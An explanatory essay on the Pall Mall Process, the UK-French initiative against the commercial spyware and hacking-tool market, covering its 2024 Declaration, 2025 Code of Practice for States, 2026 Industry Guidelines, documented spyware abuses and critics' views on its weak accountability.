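# The Pall Mall Process on commercial cyber intrusion tools as a model for AI

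## The market for hacking tools and the launch of the Pall Mall Process in 2024

The Pall Mall Process is a diplomatic initiative that the United Kingdom and France launched in London in February 2024. It aims to curb the spread and abuse of hacking tools that private companies sell, mostly to governments. Officials work on it with technology companies, civil society groups and academics, a format diplomats call multistakeholder. After a founding declaration, the Process produced a Code of Practice for States in April 2025 and a set of Industry Guidelines in November 2026. Neither text is legally binding. Advanced AI poses a similar problem, because private firms develop a capability that has many lawful uses but that a buyer can turn against other people.

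The Process calls the products and services it covers commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, or CCICs. The term includes spyware (software that secretly gives its operator access to the data or functions of someone else's phone or computer), exploits (code or techniques that use a software flaw to break into a system) and hacking for hire. The founding declaration, which appears in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), excludes "bug bounties" (rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws to them) and security testing that a system's owner has agreed to.

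### From a software flaw to a government customer

Spyware products for phones, such as Predator, all depend on mistakes in other companies' code. A researcher who finds an exploitable flaw in a web browser before the browser's maker knows about it holds a "zero-day", so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The researcher can report the flaw, perhaps for a bounty, or sell it to someone who will use it in an attack. According to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), finding flaws and writing exploits for governments has become a billion-dollar international industry over the past 20 years.

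Many sellers go through a broker, who knows which customers want what. A flaw may pass through several brokers before it reaches anyone who uses it. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) interviewed people in the trade for *Mythical Beasts*, part of a series on this market from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They distinguish brokers, who usually deal in single components, from resellers, who add training and technical support to a finished product and sell the package under their own or another name. DeSombre Bernsen found that middlemen with government connections drive up prices and erode trust between buyers and sellers. A government can almost never be sure that it alone holds an exploit it has bought.

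One exploit is seldom enough to take over a phone, because phones keep each application in a "sandbox" that stops it from reading other applications' data. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) explains how vendors get round this with a chain of exploits. The first runs the attacker's code on the phone, the second breaks out of the sandbox, and the third gains full control of the device. The attacker needs this control to install the spyware, which collects messages, location data and microphone audio and sends them to a server the attacker controls.

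The vendor assembles all this into a product. Predator comes from Cytrox, one of several surveillance firms in the Intellexa alliance. Google's analysts concluded with high confidence that Intellexa had packaged five zero-days in Chrome and Android and sold the resulting software to at least eight governments, including Egypt, Greece, Indonesia and Spain. A leaked Intellexa proposal offered the ability to infect up to ten phones at a time, plus a system for sorting the stolen data, a maintenance plan and training.

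The customer chooses the targets. In September 2023 Google and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an operator using Predator against an Egyptian opposition politician who had announced a run for president.

Vendors and customers can deal through intermediaries. Roberts and colleagues report that when Bangladesh bought surveillance technology from the Intellexa group in 2021, the group's reseller Passitora sold it to Toru Group, a Swiss broker operating out of the British Virgin Islands.

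### Pegasus and its targets

The best-documented abuses involve Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a dissident in the United Arab Emirates, received a suspicious text message on his iPhone, and analysis of it led Apple to issue an emergency update. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, a group of news organisations, reported that governments had used the spyware against journalists, activists and politicians. Korzak (2026), in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*, notes that the group worked from a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers. A number's presence on the list did not prove that the phone was infected, so forensic analysis of individual phones is stronger evidence.

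That work has turned up many cases. At El Faro, an investigative news outlet in El Salvador, Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phones of the director, Carlos Dada, and 21 colleagues. The infections ran from June 2020 to November 2021, and one reporter's phone was under surveillance for 269 days. Dada told Google that El Faro lost all its sources on the day it published the findings. In Mexico, Pegasus operators twice targeted staff of Centro Prodh, a human rights organisation that was investigating the disappearance of 43 students. The earlier attack used text messages with malicious links, written to look plausible to the man who received them, but by 2022 the attackers could infect a phone without the target clicking anything.

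Victims can often prove which tool someone used on them without learning who used it. Galina Timchenko, who runs the exiled Russian outlet Meduza, knows which days in February 2023 Pegasus was on her phone, but the country responsible remains unclear. Dada and 14 colleagues sued NSO Group in California, and he hopes the suit will force the company to name the customer. Vendors point to the use of their products against terrorism and serious crime.

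The number of people spyware operators target is uncertain. According to The Independent's *Cyber attack ‘victims’ likely to increase with rising ‘hackers for hire’ demand*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged in 2023 that irresponsible users of spyware were almost certainly targeting thousands of people a year. More recently, Starks (2026) reported on a round of Apple's warnings to its users in *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*. The victims were in those 99 countries, but the spyware's buyers may be elsewhere.

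### How large the market is

Nobody outside the industry knows its annual revenue, so researchers count participants instead. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, and an update by Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) raised the total to 561 entities in 46 countries. Both figures include investors, holding companies, suppliers and individuals as well as spyware makers. Google, which counts only vendors, was tracking about 40 in early 2024. The increase between the two Atlantic Council counts only partly reflects growth, because just 43 of the 130 entities added were established in 2024, and many of the rest had been operating unnoticed for years. The clearest change was in financing, where the number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31, making the United States the largest source of investors in the dataset.

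The other common measure is the number of governments that buy the tools. In April 2023 the NCSC estimated that more than 80 countries had bought them over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. It based the estimate on classified intelligence and on industry, academic and public sources. By April 2026 its estimate was about 100, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). Outsiders cannot check either number, and both count all buyers, though the NCSC attributed irresponsible use to only some of them.

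The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google could tie 42 of that year's zero-days to a type of attacker. Commercial vendors accounted for 18 of them and state espionage groups for 15. Private companies now work at a level that people once associated with a few intelligence agencies.

### Why earlier rules left a gap

Governments already had rules that touched on this trade. UN member states have committed to voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, under which they should respect human rights online and seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools. But the norms apply only to states, and they do not define when a product that a police force buys under its own national law counts as malicious.

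Export controls have more force. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, extended those controls to spyware. Korzak calls this the first multilateral attempt to regulate the technology directly. But each government decides on licences itself, outsiders seldom learn the reasons, and the government may be a customer of the firm applying.

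Intermediaries weaken the controls further, because a licensing officer who sees only the first sale in a chain cannot judge the last. In 2017 the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a company solely to promote its products outside Israel, in order to avoid EU export rules. A year later Bangladesh used resellers in Hungary and Thailand to obtain Israeli technology despite its own ban on trade with Israel. Graham and colleagues identified ten firms that resold Pegasus to government buyers in Mexico, apparently under contracts that disguised both the product and NSO Group's part in the sale.

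France had also tried a broader declaration. In November 2018, President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, in which governments, companies and civil society backed a short list of principles, including one against the proliferation of malicious software. The Paris Call offered no guidance on what a government should check before buying spyware or licensing a sale.

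At a summit in March 2023, British and French leaders agreed to act internationally against commercial cyber proliferation, according to BAE Systems' *Countering Irresponsible Cyber Proliferation*. Later that month, Britain and ten other countries issued a statement on the abuse of spyware. In its April assessment, the NCSC predicted that the commercial hacking sector would almost certainly expand and increase the threat over the next five years. Annabel W, an NCSC analyst, writes in *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall* that this was the forecast "if there is no change".

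### The Declaration of 6 February 2024

The launch conference took place at Lancaster House, a government mansion near Pall Mall in London. The participants adopted a twelve-paragraph declaration and an annex of working definitions. They described a growing market that widens access to intrusion tools, makes defence harder and raises the risk of unintended escalation between states. Beyond describing the problem, they agreed to little more than starting a process to set out guiding principles and policy options, and meeting again in France in 2025.

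The annex does not define the two most important terms in the Declaration's full title, "proliferation" and "irresponsible use". The Code of 2025 defines proliferation as the uncontrolled spread of CCICs that greatly increases access to them and the potential for irresponsible use. It defines irresponsible use as use that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace, without proper safeguards or contrary to international law or UN norms. The participants had already expressed the substance of this second definition in 2024, when they rejected use that threatens human rights or the stability of cyberspace, breaches international law, or lacks safeguards and oversight.

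In 2021 dozens of organisations and experts had called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology, and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression had also sought a halt until international rules were in place. The participants at Lancaster House instead recognised that many of the tools "can be used for legitimate purposes".

Korzak explains why governments hold that position. Encrypted messaging has made traditional interception much less effective, and breaking into the phone itself gets around the encryption. States whose own agencies cannot build the tools have to buy them, and would see a ban on sales as favouring stronger states. Several participants are also customers. DeSombre Bernsen, for example, describes American intelligence agencies as increasingly reliant on private suppliers of exploits. Proposing a ban would probably have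 kept such governments away.

This choice requires someone to define legitimate and responsible use, and the participants promised only to "explore the parameters" of it. María Luisa Aguilar Rodríguez of Centro Prodh, whose phone was infected with Pegasus, told Google that lawmakers who debate these tools may have institutions that can supervise them, but that the tools will also reach places where institutions are weak and there are no controls. A standard of responsible use is least effective in such places because courts and parliaments cannot enforce it.

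To organise later work the participants chose four "pillars":

- Accountability: states and companies act lawfully, and those that do not answer for it.
- Precision: developers and users avoid or limit unintended, illegal or irresponsible effects.
- Oversight: buyers and sellers both carry out checks to make sure that the activity is legal and responsible.
- Transparency: companies and their customers understand their supply chains and can trust the vendors they deal with.

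The last of these concerns only what business partners know about each other, and would not require a vendor to publish its customer list.

### Who took part

Press counts of the participants differ, so the Declaration's own list is the safest source. It included 25 states at the launch and 26 after Slovenia joined in February 2025. It also lists two regional organisations, the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council, alphabetically among the states. Separate sections list 14 industry participants and 12 from civil society and academia, some of them individual scholars.

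Google, Meta and Microsoft are the large technology firms on the list, which does not include Apple. All three make products that spyware vendors attack, so they have a commercial reason to want restraint. Most of the other companies work in cyber defence or security testing, or run bug-bounty platforms such as HackerOne and YesWeHack.

NSO Group, Intellexa and the other vendors that researchers have linked to abuses are missing from the list of participants. The Atlantic Council found the heaviest concentration of spyware businesses in Israel, India and Italy, but only Italy took part. Of the eight governments that Google named as Intellexa's customers, Greece alone is on the list. Even so, *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*, a collection of comments from the London defence think tank RUSI, counts it as a political win that some countries at the centre of Pegasus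 scandals participated.

### Who is consulted, who negotiates and who endorses

Companies, civil society and academics take part in the Process mainly through consultation. During 2024 the organisers asked for examples of good practice and received 73 responses, split roughly evenly between the public sector, industry and civil society. They discussed the resulting report at the Paris Peace Forum that November, then circulated a draft Code to governments and non-governmental participants and revised it in response to their comments. Pablo Rice, a contributor to the RUSI collection, called the consultation report useful but "low-hanging fruit", and thought civil society had by then contributed most of what it could without a text to respond to.

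Governments handle negotiation and endorsement. Companies and campaigners appear alongside states on the 2024 Declaration, but the 2025 Code is a statement by governments about their own conduct. Governments, not industry bodies, also endorsed the 2026 Industry Guidelines, as Martin (2026) notes in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*.

This departs from the precedent that inspired the Code. For private military companies, governments first agreed the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on respect for humanitarian and human rights law. A separate code of conduct then bound the companies that joined it. The Pall Mall Process has no equivalent membership for vendors. Jen Ellis, another of the RUSI contributors, urged firms to take part because they can help make the rules workable. Katharina Sommer, in the same collection, asked how a process built around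 the willing majority of the market would reach the companies whose behaviour has to change.

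## The 2025 Code of Practice for States and who supported it

The London conference ended in February 2024 with four principles but no specific measures under them. The British and French organisers invited suggestions between 14 August and 11 October that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UK-France inquiry into commercial cyber intrusion capabilities under Pall Mall Process*. They heard from 21 states, 31 respondents in industry and 21 in academia and civil society. The organisers summarised the responses in January 2025 in the UK government's *Consultation on Good Practices Summary Report*, warning that its contents were not British or French policy.

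Respondents who discussed the market's incentives put most of the blame on governments, which are the vendors' main customers and have offered rising prices. Some proposed a new international body to set standards, investigate claims of misuse and perhaps rate states and firms on their conduct. They also suggested national oversight bodies that could impose sanctions, and criminal penalties for former intelligence officials who go to work for irresponsible organisations. Others objected that such schemes would create a lot of paperwork, that states would not share information about intelligence tools, and that harsh rules on careers would drive skilled people abroad. The Code contains none of the three proposals.

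The organisers also sent states a survey of their existing practices. Foreign ministries had to consult other ministries and agencies to fill it in, according to *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (2025) by Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs who took part in the Process. Participants then sent in tracked changes to a shared draft before deciding whether to endorse the result, according to The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand*. On 3 and 4 April 2025, 45 states and international organisations met in Paris, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). Twenty-one governments endorsed the Code there.

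### How firm the commitments are

The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) gives the full text of the Code. It begins with a preface on the market and existing law, then sets out 13 commitments grouped under the four pillars. Each commitment has a list of practices, with 47 in total across the commitments.

Of those 47 practices, 17 begin with "exploring opportunities" or a close variant. A government can satisfy these by holding a meeting, without ever adopting the measure. Many others apply only "where applicable", "as appropriate" or "to the extent possible". These phrases weaken the practices less, because a government can decide when a measure fits its circumstances but is still expected to have it. The whole list is also subject to national law.

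### Accountability: exports, purchasing, penalties and victims

The export provision, 8.b, is among the Code's more specific. A licensing authority would approve a sale only to a specific end user and for a defined lawful purpose, and only if neither raised concerns about misuse or diversion. It would also consider the risk of internal repression or serious human rights abuses. Because approval would depend on the end user and not only on a reseller, the provision addresses the chains of intermediaries that Intellexa and NSO Group used.

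However, all of this applies "where applicable and as appropriate", and the supporters added that controls should not impose "undue market restrictions" on states. Respondents to the consultation had pointed out that many control regimes do not cover exploits, yet governments would only explore updating those regimes. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) advises the Code's supporters on how to apply such controls to CCICs.

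Provision 8.c covers government purchasing. Supporters intend to assess their vendors against cybersecurity standards and human rights law. Excluding vendors that fail would make the assessment effective, but governments would only explore "formal processes to debar" them. The United States had already gone further on its own. President Biden's executive order banned federal agencies from using commercial spyware that could pose security risks or that foreign actors had misused, according to The Record's *Pall Mall Process to tackle commercial hacking proliferation raises more concerns*.

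Under 8.d, governments would identify penalties, such as criminal proceedings and financial or travel restrictions, for people and firms that carry out, facilitate or benefit from irresponsible use. "Facilitate" and "benefit" are broad enough to cover brokers and investors as well as the vendor. That breadth is useful because firms under sanctions may rebrand or move to another country, as respondents to the consultation noted. Penalties are also harder to evade when several governments impose them together. Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* urges researchers to publish their findings, including maps of suppliers and buyers, in a form that officials can act on. However, 8.d only asks governments to identify penalties, not to impose them, and in January 2025 The Record reported that no other participating country had followed Washington's visa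 restrictions and sanctions on the industry.

Provision 8.e covers victims. Governments would provide procedures for redress "where necessary", including access to courts or other remedies, and give security advice to journalists, human rights defenders and officials at high risk. Respondents had asked for more, including compensation and technical, legal and mental health support. They had also said that a victim may be unable or unwilling to turn to a government that could be the attacker. The Code does not solve this problem, and its supporters went no further than "exploring" new channels for reporting abuse.

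### Precision, oversight and transparency

The precision pillar deals mainly with a government's own use of the tools. It contains one of the few unqualified statements in the Code, that governments will ensure their use of CCICs "does not violate human rights and fundamental freedoms". The tests for individual operations are looser, because each state chooses its own principles. The suggested principles include proportionality, necessity and subsidiarity (using an intrusive tool only when a less intrusive one is unavailable). A state could therefore support the Code without agreeing to use spyware only as a last resort.

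Provision 10.a, on oversight, would subject government use to review by a court, a parliament or another independent authority. Officials would follow a clear authorisation process and record their decisions, and the reviewers would receive enough resources and technical knowledge to understand the tools. During drafting, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, had asked for provisions to make oversight bodies effective. The final version includes "guarantees of independence, impartiality, and effectiveness". It does not include the power to punish that some respondents wanted, and reporting on the reviewers' work is another item to explore.

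Provision 10.b addresses officials who learn to break into systems while working for a government and then sell that skill. It is the weakest of the 13 commitments because it commits States only to exploring two practices: controls on researchers who contract with governments, and incentives and deterrents for other specialists.

The transparency pillar includes know-your-vendor and know-your-customer rules (11.b). Firms that sell to governments would have to find out who supplies them, who their buyers are and what the product is for. A government could then check, before signing a contract, whether a firm on a restricted list was in the supply chain. Here too, the supporters would explore the idea "where relevant". The wording covers only "vendors to Governments", which seems to leave out brokers who sell exploits solely to other companies. Even willing vendors would struggle to comply,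 because buyers can hide behind shell companies. Under the same provision, governments would define a process for deciding what to do with the software flaws they discover. Britain and the United States already have processes for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the manufacturer.

### Governments as regulators, customers and users

British officials describe the Code as recommendations for states as regulators, customers and responsible users. Paulus groups these recommendations into five mechanisms: rules for suppliers, rules for the government's own use, measures that shape the national industry and its workforce, support for victims, and international cooperation. The first two cover most of what is new in the Code, and the scope of each depends on the government's role.

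As a regulator, a government can license exports and prosecute firms, but mostly only within its jurisdiction. Sanctions reach somewhat further, since a foreign vendor may need the sanctioning country's banks or want to travel there. As a customer, a government can influence any firm that wants to sell to it, wherever the firm is based. As a user, it controls only its own agencies, though these include the police forces and intelligence services that choose the targets.

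Purchasing is the most promising of these roles because governments pay for most of this market, but purchasing rules can have unintended effects. Respondents to the consultation described a government that let its agencies buy a tool for only one purpose and required them to buy it again for each later use. The rule nominally restrained the agencies, but the number of transactions rose and the market grew.

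Paulus counts limits on buying from irresponsible suppliers among the Code's "punitive measures and regulations". She puts know-your-customer rules and human rights checks by vendors among the proposals to which states do not commit. This distinction overstates the commitment to limits on buying, since the Code's supporters promised only to explore all three measures.

She also criticises the scope of the Process, which excludes free hacking tools, published exploits and tools that governments develop themselves. A state with a strong intelligence service can therefore support the Code and leave many of its own tools out of the discussion.

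### The supporters, from 21 to 27

CyberScoop's *Voluntary ‘Pall Mall Process’ seeks to curb spyware abuses* lists the 21 governments that endorsed the Code at the conference: Austria, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Kosovo, Luxembourg, Moldova, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Austria and Hungary, which have had spyware scandals, had not joined the 2024 Declaration.

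The United States sent a delegation to Paris but did not endorse the text there. One delegation member, JD Work of the National Security Council, shocked some delegates in a workshop by saying that technical safeguards against abuse were impossible and that the best way to make bad actors behave was for them to know that "we'll kill them". The Record understood that he was speaking metaphorically. Nearly a week after the conference, the State Department announced that the United States would sign, as Smalley reported in *US to sign Pall Mall pact aimed at countering spyware abuses*. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told her that the decision showed spyware to be "a really bipartisan issue". Some participants had doubted that the Trump administration would take an interest.

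Romania, Finland and South Korea joined as well, and the list of 25 April 2025 had 25 names. The last two supporters were Latvia and Belgium. The UK government gives no date for Latvia and recorded Belgium's support on 23 October 2025. The total was still 27 in July 2026, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

Nineteen of the 27 supporters are members of the European Union, and only Ghana, Japan, South Korea and the United States are outside Europe. Paulus lists Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland as places where the state has abused spyware, and Austria, Germany, Hungary, Ireland and Luxembourg as present or former homes of vendors. The United States has many spyware investors. The group is narrow, but these governments have problems to address at home, so their support could matter if it leads to domestic action.

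### The absentees and their reasons

Israel, India and Spain have endorsed neither the 2024 Declaration nor the Code. Israel and India are two of the industry's main centres, and Google named Spain as an Intellexa customer. The Record reported that Israel and India chose not to take part in the London conference. Neither The Record nor Panagiotopoulos gives an official explanation from any of the three governments, so accounts of their motives are conjecture.

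Israel and India presumably stayed out to protect their industries. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that the absence of such states was unsurprising to some extent, but that Spain's was "striking". Spain's spyware scandal might make its government wary of the subject, but that is not enough to explain its absence, since Greece, Hungary and Poland have had such scandals too and all endorsed the Code. Having vendors at home is not enough either, since Italy, another centre of the industry, endorsed it.

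Several governments that backed the Declaration did not support the Code, including Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with Britain and the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. The Record suggested that elections were probably the reason in Canada and Australia. That may explain why they did not sign in April, but both countries had voted by early May 2025 and neither was among the later supporters.

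Singapore also dropped out between the two texts, and most of Asia, Africa and Latin America never joined. The Strategist's *Keeping the Indo-Pacific on board with the global anti-spyware movement* gives some general reasons, including limited capacity, scepticism about international initiatives and a belief that surveillance is vital to national security. James Shires, who runs the cyber research group Virtual Routes, told The Record that there is a sense of unfairness, and that some developing states find it ironic that Britain and France want to restrict access to these tools while championing their own spyware industries. Both accounts are plausible, but they come from outsiders, not from the governments concerned.

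### Whether the Code normalises spyware

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, welcomed the Code with reservations in *One Step Forward?* (Just Security, May 2025). She praised its many references to human rights law and its emphasis on accountability. She mainly objected that its supporters accept a legitimate state market for spyware. Governments that used to dodge questions about spyware now openly affirm its use, and she fears that the language of preventing "irresponsible use" will enable use more than restrain it.

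She contrasts this with a joint statement of 2024, in which the United States and other governments spoke of countering the proliferation of commercial spyware. The shift is smaller than she suggests, because that passage covered only spyware "that has been or risks being misused", and the participants in London had recognised legitimate uses more than a year before the Code. The change in Paris was that governments set out conditions for their own use. A government accused of spying on a journalist could now reply that it follows the Code, and looser conditions make that reply easier.

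Ní Aoláin's complaint about those conditions is therefore more damaging. She argues that spyware must be a last resort under strict judicial control, and that governments without independent judicial oversight should not be able to obtain it. The Code's supporters agreed only that oversight "may incorporate" principles such as lawfulness, necessity and proportionality. She points out that the Code uses "may" rather than "must", although states already have binding human rights obligations whenever they buy or use these tools.

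Paulus shares part of this concern, noting that the Code gives no guidance on practices that comply with domestic law but violate internationally recognised human rights. She also thinks the Process could increase proliferation, because purchases by responsible governments still add to demand, and a government that behaves well today may be replaced by one that does not.

By 2026 Ní Aoláin had hardened her position. She told Panagiotopoulos that the Process moves states "from a denialism of use to an embrace of use". In a policy paper that June she argued that some uses of spyware may be inherently incompatible with European states' human rights obligations, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *The Human Rights Center and European Digital Rights Held a Brussels Press* (2026). If she is right, better procedures cannot make those uses acceptable, and the Code is missing its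 most important part, a list of forbidden uses. Amirfar (2026) also wants firmer law, calling on states in *Tackling Spyware Abuse* to work toward a binding and enforceable framework.

### Accountability and the case for a small group

The Code sets no consequences for governments that ignore it. Its supporters "intend to regularly review progress", but they set no timetable and named no body to carry out the reviews. Paulus thinks this is a serious flaw, and told Panagiotopoulos that the document becomes "a mere declaration of intent" without an accountability mechanism.

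Paulus had proposed a remedy a year earlier. A group of researchers and campaigners, funded by governments and industry, would record violations and progress. Governments would write national reports and complete a standard survey, and a secretariat could publish anonymised results. The supporters would discuss deadlines and consequences only after that. Paulus still thought it extremely unlikely that such like-minded states would publicly accuse one another, and expected civil society to do the naming and shaming.

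She thinks the gap exists because many governments would refuse anything stricter. States with less well-resourced militaries and intelligence agencies regard commercial tools as important to their security, and she thinks they are unlikely to volunteer for scrutiny. She is predicting how governments would behave, not defending a lack of supervision. Her prediction is consistent with the views of some respondents, who told the organisers in 2024 that they doubted an international oversight body could work in so sensitive a field. If she is right, critics should also expect less from a treaty, since a government that will not accept review under a voluntary text has even less reason to sign a binding one.

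Paulus makes a more positive case for the coalition's size. She told Panagiotopoulos that earlier cyber diplomacy gathered many states and "brought few results", whereas Britain and France chose a small group and a narrow problem. She adds that the drafting started new debates inside governments. She considers the United Nations a poor alternative because Western states are in conflict with Russia and China. Some respondents to the consultation had similarly argued for agreeing on robust principles first, even if only a few countries sign, because each additional participant may lower the standard.

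The Strategist favours the opposite approach. Countries would enter through a first tier that required little more than a declaration of intent, basic openness about purchases and minimal oversight. They would then receive technical help and work toward independent regulators and vendor licensing. This would bring in more of the states where people suffer abuse, but those states would have to do very little at the start.

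The Code's wording only partly supports the argument for a small group. More than a third of its practices are things to explore, though like-minded states should have been able to agree on firm rules. One likely reason is that these governments agree more readily about other countries' spyware than about their own. Before the Paris conference, Allison Pytlak, a contributor to the RUSI collection, had said the real test was whether capable governments would restrain themselves as well as others. The coalition also shrank when it turned to the companies. Fourteen governments adopted the Industry Guidelines in November 2026, Martin reported, about half as many as support the Code.

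## The 2026 guidelines for industry and the record so far

After the governments agreed on a Code for themselves, the UK government (2025) consulted on good practice for the industry from 20 November to 22 December 2025. Respondents had to register before they received the questionnaire, and British officials warned that they might share contact details with France. Responding did not commit anyone to the Process or make them a member.

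The organisers sought a wide range of views. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion* quotes the NCSC's description of a market of researchers, developers, brokers, resellers, investors, operators and customers, who all have a role in encouraging responsible use. British and French officials particularly wanted to hear from people who work in this market, to understand their motives. They asked about due diligence, vendor vetting, accountability and redress, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Center was itself concerned that the Code's references to controls on researchers could lead to licensing rules that restrict legitimate security work.

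The consultation drew 68 responses, 27 of them from private industry, including companies in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Panagiotopoulos reports that the organisers stressed customer vetting, supply chain checks and openness about beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns a company) in their summary. Firms followed these practices unevenly, depending on their size, maturity and commitment. The overall market is probably worse than the summary suggests, because vendors that don't vet their customers have little reason to answer a government questionnaire about vetting.

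Ní Aoláin complained to Panagiotopoulos that the drafting was "moving very quickly without substantive engagement" from human rights experts or civil society. Diplomats replied that everyone had faced tight deadlines because of international demand for swift action. Outside pressure may still have had some effect. Pytlak, who runs the cyber programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks (2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*) that the text had at first emphasised national security and proliferation more, and that the negotiators reached a better balance with human rights.

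### What the Industry Guidelines ask of firms

Governments adopted the Industry Guidelines on 11 November 2026, at the third Pall Mall conference. The Guidelines have four pillars: compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance. Firms should obey export controls, set up a risk assessment process, restrict access to their products with technical measures such as encryption, and continuously monitor who can use them. They should also vet their customers and maintain systems for reporting abuse, according to Martin.

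The recommendations cover businesses that finance intrusion tools as well as those that develop or sell them. Covering investors matters because they are easier to reach than many vendors. The United States, the largest source of investors in the Atlantic Council's data, is among the governments that endorsed the Guidelines.

Under the 2026 guidelines, companies should halt sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. This is a fairly low threshold, since a vendor would not have to wait for forensic proof, which can take years and often fails to identify the customer. Ending support matters because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits, so a customer who receives no updates gradually loses the ability to infect phones. The rule's weakness is that the vendor decides whether a risk is credible and loses revenue if it decides that it is. The advice on victims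 is weaker still, since firms need only "consider" remedies for human rights abuses.

Firms that ignore the Guidelines face no penalties. They cannot be expelled either, because governments endorsed the text and no vendor had to sign it. Martin reports that pressure to comply should come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. A ministry could, for example, make the Guidelines binding on its suppliers by writing them into its purchasing contracts.

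The French Foreign Ministry said that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code", because governments had given their word before their peers, industries and citizens. But it also said the Guidelines do not call into question uses that states consider legitimate in national security, defence, cybersecurity or the fight against organised crime. A vendor could cite that assurance whenever a customer describes a doubtful operation as a matter of national security.

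### Fourteen endorsements

Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, and 14 governments endorsed the Guidelines. At the Paris conference in April 2025, which had similar attendance, 21 governments endorsed the Code, and several more did so later. Endorsements made at the conference itself therefore fell by a third, even though the Guidelines are less demanding of governments and more demanding of companies.

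Martin names six of the 14 endorsers: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. All six also support the Code. The Code has 27 supporters, so at least 13 of them did not endorse the Guidelines. Martin says 15 did not, which would be correct only if two of the endorsers had never backed the Code. He adds that their reasons are unclear.

The significance of the drop depends on which governments did not endorse the Guidelines. If Ireland and Luxembourg did not, for instance, the Guidelines would lack the support of two countries that Paulus lists as present or former homes of vendors. Some governments may need more time, as Finland, Romania and South Korea did with the Code. The six known endorsers do include large buyers and Italy, one of the industry's main centres.

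### Kill switches, binding law and the fear of rehabilitation

Access Now had wanted more transparency and stronger due diligence, and had campaigned for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable its product after the sale. Governments have reason to dislike kill switches, since few intelligence agencies would want a foreign company to be able to stop an operation halfway through. Krapiva told Starks that the Guidelines reflected the "often contradicting views" of states, industry, academics, ethical hackers and civil society, and that Access Now would keep working with the Process.

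Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, was more critical and doubted that spyware vendors fulfil even their most basic duties under human rights standards. She wants governments to set clear limits on use, attach binding conditions to public purchasing, scrutinise the whole supply chain, guarantee that victims learn of the surveillance and can obtain a remedy, and replace voluntary guidance with enforceable law. Much of this does not require a treaty. Any of the 14 endorsing governments could put conditions in its own contracts next year, and those that refused could not easily blame the difficulty of international negotiation.

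Critics also pointed out that the Process does not address the need for binding law to keep intrusion tools away from non-state groups. Customer vetting helps with this only when the vendor wants to know who is buying.

Another fear is that a company such as NSO Group could use the Process to restore its reputation and weaken the effect of sanctions. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that they would not consult companies or individuals that are under sanctions, face restrictions for irresponsible conduct, or are involved in legal proceedings in a participating state. This rule is sensible for meetings, but a vendor could still announce that it follows the Guidelines, and no body exists to check the claim. The rule also depends on decisions that national governments make for their own reasons. If the United States removed NSO Group from its trade blacklist, one ground for excluding the company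 would disappear, although lawsuits could still keep it out.

### What governments have done since the Code

Britain and France run quarterly workshops where the Code's supporters discuss how to strengthen their national rules and share good practice. They have also held events in the Western Balkans, Southeast Asia and Latin America to attract new participants, and planned a workshop in Africa for autumn 2026. Despite these efforts, the group has yet to grow; it still had 27 members when the Guidelines appeared.

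The export control guide that Brockmann wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is a more tangible product, because licensing offices can use it without waiting for new legislation. Its publication is only a step towards implementation, which should be judged by whether officials refuse or attach conditions to sales they would previously have approved.

Pytlak told Starks that countries "are doing things at a national level" but that nobody has a clear way to track them, because "there isn't really a feedback or reporting mechanism". This problem is narrower than the Code's lack of consequences for governments that ignore it. A government that has kept all its promises still has no agreed place to report that, and outsiders cannot compare its record with those of other governments.

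Even with good reporting, it would be hard to show that the Code caused a change in policy. A government that tightens its licensing rules after endorsing the Code may have planned to do so anyway, and governments that already intended to act were probably the most willing to endorse it. The standard survey that Paulus proposed would help. If the organisers repeated the survey they sent to states before drafting the Code, researchers could see which practices had become more common and whether the Code's supporters had changed more than other states. Britain and France intend to monitor progress and measure the effect of their recommendations, and participants in the November conference discussed how to implement both texts more concretely. Pytlak thinks the Process will need "to show some results soon" to keep its support.

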